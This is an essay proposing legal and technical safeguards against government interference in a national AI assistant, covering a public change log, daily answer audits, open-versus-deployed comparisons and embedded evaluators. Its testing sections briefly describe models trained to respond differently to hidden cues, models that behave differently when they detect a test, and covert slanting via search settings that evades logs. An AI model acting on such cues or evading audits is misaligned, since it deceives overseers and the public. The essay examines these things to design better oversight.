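Congress told American officials to respect VOA's independence but never defined what they must not do, and Michael Pack was able to repeal the one regulation that did. An assistant's charter should therefore set out what officials must not do, in a law that ministers cannot change alone. It could bar ministers, officials and anyone acting for them from asking the operator, its staff or its suppliers to change what the assistant tells people about public affairs. The ban should list every place where someone could make such a change, including the training data, the scoring of answers, the system prompt, the search sources and the filter. It should cover requests as well as orders, since an organisation that depends on a ministry for money may treat a request as an order. It should also prevent ministries from making such changes a condition of a grant,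 licence or contract.

Officials would still have two open ways to influence an answer. A ministry that thought an answer was wrong could complain on the same terms as any citizen. A court or a published law could also require the assistant to omit information, for instance to protect a trial. The assistant would then have to tell users what kind of information was missing and why, as OpenAI promises to do in local versions of ChatGPT.

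The charter should have no expiry date, unlike the BBC's present one. It should also guarantee a minimum service in named languages, because USAGM stopped most of VOA's language services without editing a story.

A parliamentary majority could still repeal these protections. It could also pass a general law, such as a ban on undermining confidence in disaster relief, that would cover the flood-relief audit without mentioning the assistant. A constitutional guarantee would be harder to evade, but few countries will amend their constitution to protect an AI assistant. No definition of interference covers a chief executive who guesses what the minister would like and acts on it unasked.

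### The board and the budget

Trump removed six of the seven members of the board that protected VOA's director, and Boris Johnson's government chose a BBC chair who later resigned over contacts he had not disclosed. An assistant's board therefore needs protection from government control over both dismissals and appointments. It could have nine members serving nine-year terms, with one seat opening each year. An independent commission would propose each new member, and a parliamentary committee would confirm the choice by a two-thirds vote. A government that lasted four years could then influence four seats, one short of a majority. Ministers could dismiss a member only by proving misconduct in court, and members would stay until their successors arrived, so a government could not paralyse the board by leaving seats empty.

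A party in power for nine years would have influenced every seat. By then only the two-thirds vote would protect the board, and the main parties could get round that by dividing the seats between them. Such a board might protect the assistant from the government but discourage it from reporting scandals that embarrass both sides.

The budget should run for at least five years and be renewed well away from an election. British ministers trimmed a multi-year BBC settlement in 2023 by choosing a lower measure of inflation, so the agreement should fix the measure as well as the amount. If the state supplies computing time instead of cash, as it largely does for Apertus, the agreement should guarantee that too. A government could still weaken the assistant by giving it expensive new duties, such as answering tax questions in 20 languages, for the same money.

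### Published rules and a public log

When the White House published its list of complaints about VOA, nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as proof of bias. A public behaviour specification would give an assistant's critics and defenders the same standard for judging its answers. It should include example answers to questions about the home government. No operator should be able to override it with a private instruction, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers can override those companies' rules. A government could defeat the specification by getting a vague clause into it, such as the Apertus Charter's concern for "public trust". It could also leave the specification unchanged and get someone to alter the private guide for scoring answers in post-training, so the operator should publish that guide too.

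Historians cannot settle whether Anthony Eden planned to take over the BBC in 1956, because the story depends on two men's memories. An assistant's operator could avoid similar uncertainty by keeping a public log. The operator would record any government request about content within two working days, along with the office that made it and its own response. The log would also show every change to the system prompt, the search settings and the filter, with the old and new versions, the reason and the names of two people who approved it. Some filter entries, such as phrases connected with making weapons, would have to stay confidential, but the board and outside evaluators should be able to read them.

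In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. xAI called the change unauthorised, restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had got around xAI's existing review process, and that the company promised further checks and a team to monitor answers around the clock.

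Users noticed this change quickly because the answers were absurd. If the new prompt had made Grok call a procurement scandal "a procedural matter", users would have had little reason to take a screenshot.

Publishing prompts did not fully solve the problem either. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this line had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. A national operator could also set its servers to reject any prompt that is not already in the public log.

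Even a complete record of prompts would not show changes made elsewhere in the system. In February 2025 xAI admitted that an instruction in Grok's prompt had shielded Musk and Trump from being named as sources of misinformation. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction, and suggests that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training, though routine updates might have had the same effect. Still, xAI disclosed more than some larger rivals. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no disclosure of system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

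### Staff, complaints and courts

Pack's appointees put pressure on VOA's journalists mainly through personnel decisions. Staff of a national assistant should have a right to refuse a banned instruction and to report it to someone outside the organisation. An employer who dismisses or transfers them soon afterwards should have to prove that it did so for another reason. Contractors and suppliers' engineers need the same protection, because they may be the only people who see a banned change being made. These protections work less well than in a newsroom, because if only three engineers control the system prompt, a manager can hire three who will not object.

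The BBC's standards committee knew about the *Panorama* edit for months before the public did. A complaints body for an assistant should be independent of both the operator and the ministry, publish its findings without their permission and be able to order corrections. The simplest way to make it ineffective is to understaff it, so that it doesn't rule on answers given during an election campaign until months after the vote.

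The law should also specify who can sue, including staff, users and press associations, and should require a first hearing within 48 hours. The court order to resume VOA's programmes came more than five weeks after the shutdown, roughly the length of a British election campaign. Because governments can also comply slowly, the operator should have to return to the last settings in the public log until the judge decides.

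### Repeated tests of the public service

These rules work only if somebody notices when they are broken. The cheapest way to look for breaches is to ask the assistant questions every day and compare its answers with the previous day's. Auditors should ask in every language the service offers, using ordinary accounts inside the country. They should check the answers against a list of essential facts for each current controversy and run the paired tests already described. They should also keep some questions secret until after use, so that the operator cannot train the model on them.

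Daily testing can find even rare changes. If the assistant softens a fraction *p* of its answers, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it softens one answer in a hundred, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is about 5 per cent. The auditor would need many more tests to show that the softened answers were part of a pattern, because models also make occasional mistakes.

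The formula fails if the softening depends on something the tests never include. Developers can train a model to answer differently when a cue appears, such as the name of a marginal constituency or a remark that the user has not decided how to vote. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Questions volunteered by real citizens would help with both problems, since nobody can train a model to tell them apart from ordinary use.

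### Comparing the open model with the deployed one

If the operator publishes the model's weights, its system prompt and its search settings, outsiders can run their own copy and ask it and the public service the same questions. Suppose the copy omits the flood-relief audit from 3 per cent of its answers and the public service omits it from 15 per cent. If the tests are large enough to rule out chance, the difference must come from something on the operator's servers, such as an unpublished instruction, a filter, different search results or different weights.

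Testing the weights alone would not show this. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, warned in October 2026 that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A government that buys a closed commercial model cannot let testers make the comparison unless the supplier keeps an unmodified version available to them.

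The comparison cannot reveal a slant trained into the released weights, because both copies would give the same softened answer. Auditors could look for such a slant by comparing the new version with earlier ones, and the finished model with its base version, as researchers did with Qwen. They might establish that the change happened during post-training, but not who wanted it.

### Disclosure of training data

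Published pretraining data, like that of Apertus, lets outsiders check whether it includes the audit and how much of the text about the flood comes from the ministry. Post-training data matters more for detecting deliberate slant, because a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior.

Those examples need not mention floods or ministers. An operator could reward reassuring answers about hospitals, banks and schools, and the model might extend the habit to the procurement scandal. A researcher who searched the files for political terms would find nothing. The operator could also leave some files out of the release. The surest way to detect that is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. Universities could afford to repeat a small post-training run, but few could repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens.

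### Evaluators inside the developer

People who work inside the developer's offices can examine unpublished material, including discarded versions, drafts of the scoring guide and staff messages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent safety incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. The same would apply to a political slant someone introduced in training.

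METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has worked under both weak and strong terms. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. In October Anthropic gave a METR team access much like an employee's, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) compares all four agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

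| Evaluator and company | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | One model, including its raw reasoning, over a remote connection | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff in the offices, with tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic decides what falls into the categories it can redact |
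| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

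These agreements concern dangers such as models that deceive their developers, and none is known to cover political answers. They are also voluntary. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A national assistant's charter could require the access and prevent the operator from withdrawing it after a bad report.

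Evaluators may have the right to publish their conclusions but not enough of the evidence for readers to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it was unable to discuss. If evaluators reported on similar terms that a national assistant favoured the government, the minister would call the finding partisan and nobody could check it. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues similarly that safety research cannot develop standards from private judgements, because it has no settled methods. A public assistant has fewer commercial secrets to protect, so its charter could restrict redactions to personal data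 and security weaknesses, and let a judge settle disputes over them. The charter should not allow a general exception for national security, because ministers would decide when to invoke it.

One of OpenAI's conditions would be particularly harmful in a political case. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. At VOA, some of the best evidence of interference was a journalist's text message. An evaluator of a state-linked assistant must be free to publish what staff report, with their names removed, even if management denies it.

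Transluce offers a better precedent on money and disputes. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, publicly reports which of its access requests OpenAI declined, and can take disagreements to a board committee that also receives its unredacted findings. But evaluators who are independent of a company may still depend on the government, which is the greater danger for a national assistant. A parliament could pay them through a fund that ministers do not control, or universities in several countries could share the work. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding and independence.

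Residents can miss things too. An operator could have a contractor do the sensitive training elsewhere and deliver only the finished weights, or could postpone it until a six-week visit ended. The records may contain nothing suspicious if a manager gave the instruction aloud. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the exercise may achieve little if the findings do not influence the developer's decisions.

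### A minister's request before an election

Three weeks before an election, the minister responsible for flood relief calls the assistant's chief executive. The assistant keeps telling people that auditors found 14 of 60 contracts were awarded without the required bidding. The minister wants the assistant to begin with the speed of the relief effort and describe the contracts as a procedural matter.

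If the chief executive follows the charter, the answers stay as they are and the request appears in the public log two days later. The minister says it was a private conversation about accuracy, and may have a point, because some answers leave out the ministry's argument that emergency rules allowed the awards. The ministry then makes a formal complaint. The complaints body asks the assistant 1,000 varied questions and finds the argument missing from 180 answers. It orders a correction, which gives citizens a more complete answer but is not the change the minister asked for. It then repeats the test to check that the answers still include the audit's finding.

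Suppose that the chief executive wants to please the minister. Adding a line to the system prompt would require a second signature and appear in the log, so a contractor quietly changes the search settings instead. The ministry's pages now come first, and the audit usually drops out of the results. Outside auditors ask the assistant 400 differently worded questions a day, and the number of answers that omit the audit rises from about 12 to 60. That is a rise of 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 16, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The auditors' own copy of the model, running on the published settings, still omits the audit only 3 per cent of the time, so the fault must be on the operator's servers.

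An engineer shows the resident evaluators the real search settings. The evaluators publish the discrepancy the next morning, and a press association asks a judge to intervene. The operator must restore the last logged settings before the hearing. Some citizens have already received misleading answers for a few days, and those who never ask the assistant again will not learn of the correction unless they agreed to receive notices.

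The arrangement works much less well if the pressure comes earlier and is unspoken. Suppose that a year before the election, the chief executive knows the budget is due for renewal soon afterwards. Managers ask the post-training team for "calmer" answers about emergencies. No minister has called, so the log of requests is empty. The next version still mentions the 14 contracts, but only after two sentences about how quickly help arrived. It passes the test for essential facts, and it passes the paired tests because it is just as calm about foreign governments, although only the home government is standing for election. The evaluators can publish the scoring guide and examples of how the answers changed. Voters and politicians would then have to argue about whether calm was a reasonable aim, since no rule clearly forbids it.

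### Objections

Cost is the most obvious difficulty. Chatham House's £250 million is a small sum for competing with the largest AI companies, and a weak assistant will have few users to protect. Keir Starmer announced a £400 million plan in 2026 as part of a push for British AI, while the start-up Cosine recruited banks and defence companies to support a model trained entirely on British infrastructure, according to City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*. The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain needs a national open-source AI lab rather than its own ChatGPT. In Canada, a University of Ottawa white paper advises against joining a race to build the biggest general model.

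A national assistant could adapt an open model, as AI Singapore does, so it does not need to win that race. McKelvey prefers small, efficient models anyway. Checking the answers is cheap by comparison. At 2p a question, 1,000 questions a day would cost £7,300 a year, although the people who keep the lists of facts up to date would cost far more. The objection still counts against training a large model from scratch merely to have an independent assistant.

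Critics may also fear that, if ministers cannot interfere, a few engineers with similar politics could decide what millions of people read. xAI blamed Grok's February 2025 instruction on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, so insiders can change a chatbot's political answers. The log and the two signatures should therefore apply to staff as well as ministers, and the legal protection should cover people who refuse or report interference but not those who rewrite answers on their own initiative. Outside tests would catch a slant towards the opposition as readily as one towards the government. They would be less likely to catch assumptions that the engineers and auditors share, so the auditors should come from across the political spectrum.

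Kari Lake and Lisa Nandy have each argued, from very different positions, that elected politicians should keep some control over a broadcaster that the public pays for. Under this arrangement, parliament would still write the charter, set the budget, approve the principles in the behaviour specification and question the chief executive. It could also close the assistant by passing a law. Ministers would lose only the power to change particular answers in private. This is a weaker response to Lake and Nandy's concern when the outside bodies perform badly, because voters cannot remove a commissioner. Fixed terms and published reasons for decisions only partly make up for that.

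The arrangement also assumes that the country controls the technology. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) points out that the large American AI companies remain subject to American law even if they put their data centres in Canada. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. An operator can protect itself from a sudden cut-off by downloading an open model and keeping a second one ready. But it would still need imported chips, and further training may not remove all the political restrictions in a foreign model. Most countries cannot be fully independent of foreign suppliers, so the operator should publish which suppliers it depends on and how long it could run without each one.

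The hardest objection to answer is that governments should leave political questions to existing assistants. Many people already use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, whose developers have less reason to protect a minister in a small country. A public assistant would give that minister something new to control. The money could instead pay for an independent body to test every popular assistant in the national language and publish the results. The government could also put audits, court rulings and parliamentary records online in a form that any model can read.

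A country whose language the commercial assistants handle well would probably do better to spend the money on a testing body than on its own assistant. Commercial assistants also face political pressure, as their refusals to criticise some foreign rulers show. The case for a public assistant is stronger where the commercial ones work badly in the national language, or where a government will build one anyway and can only choose whether to protect its independence. In both situations the testing body should still come first, because it costs far less than an assistant, is useful even if the assistant is never built, and can start recording answers before any minister has a reason to want them changed.
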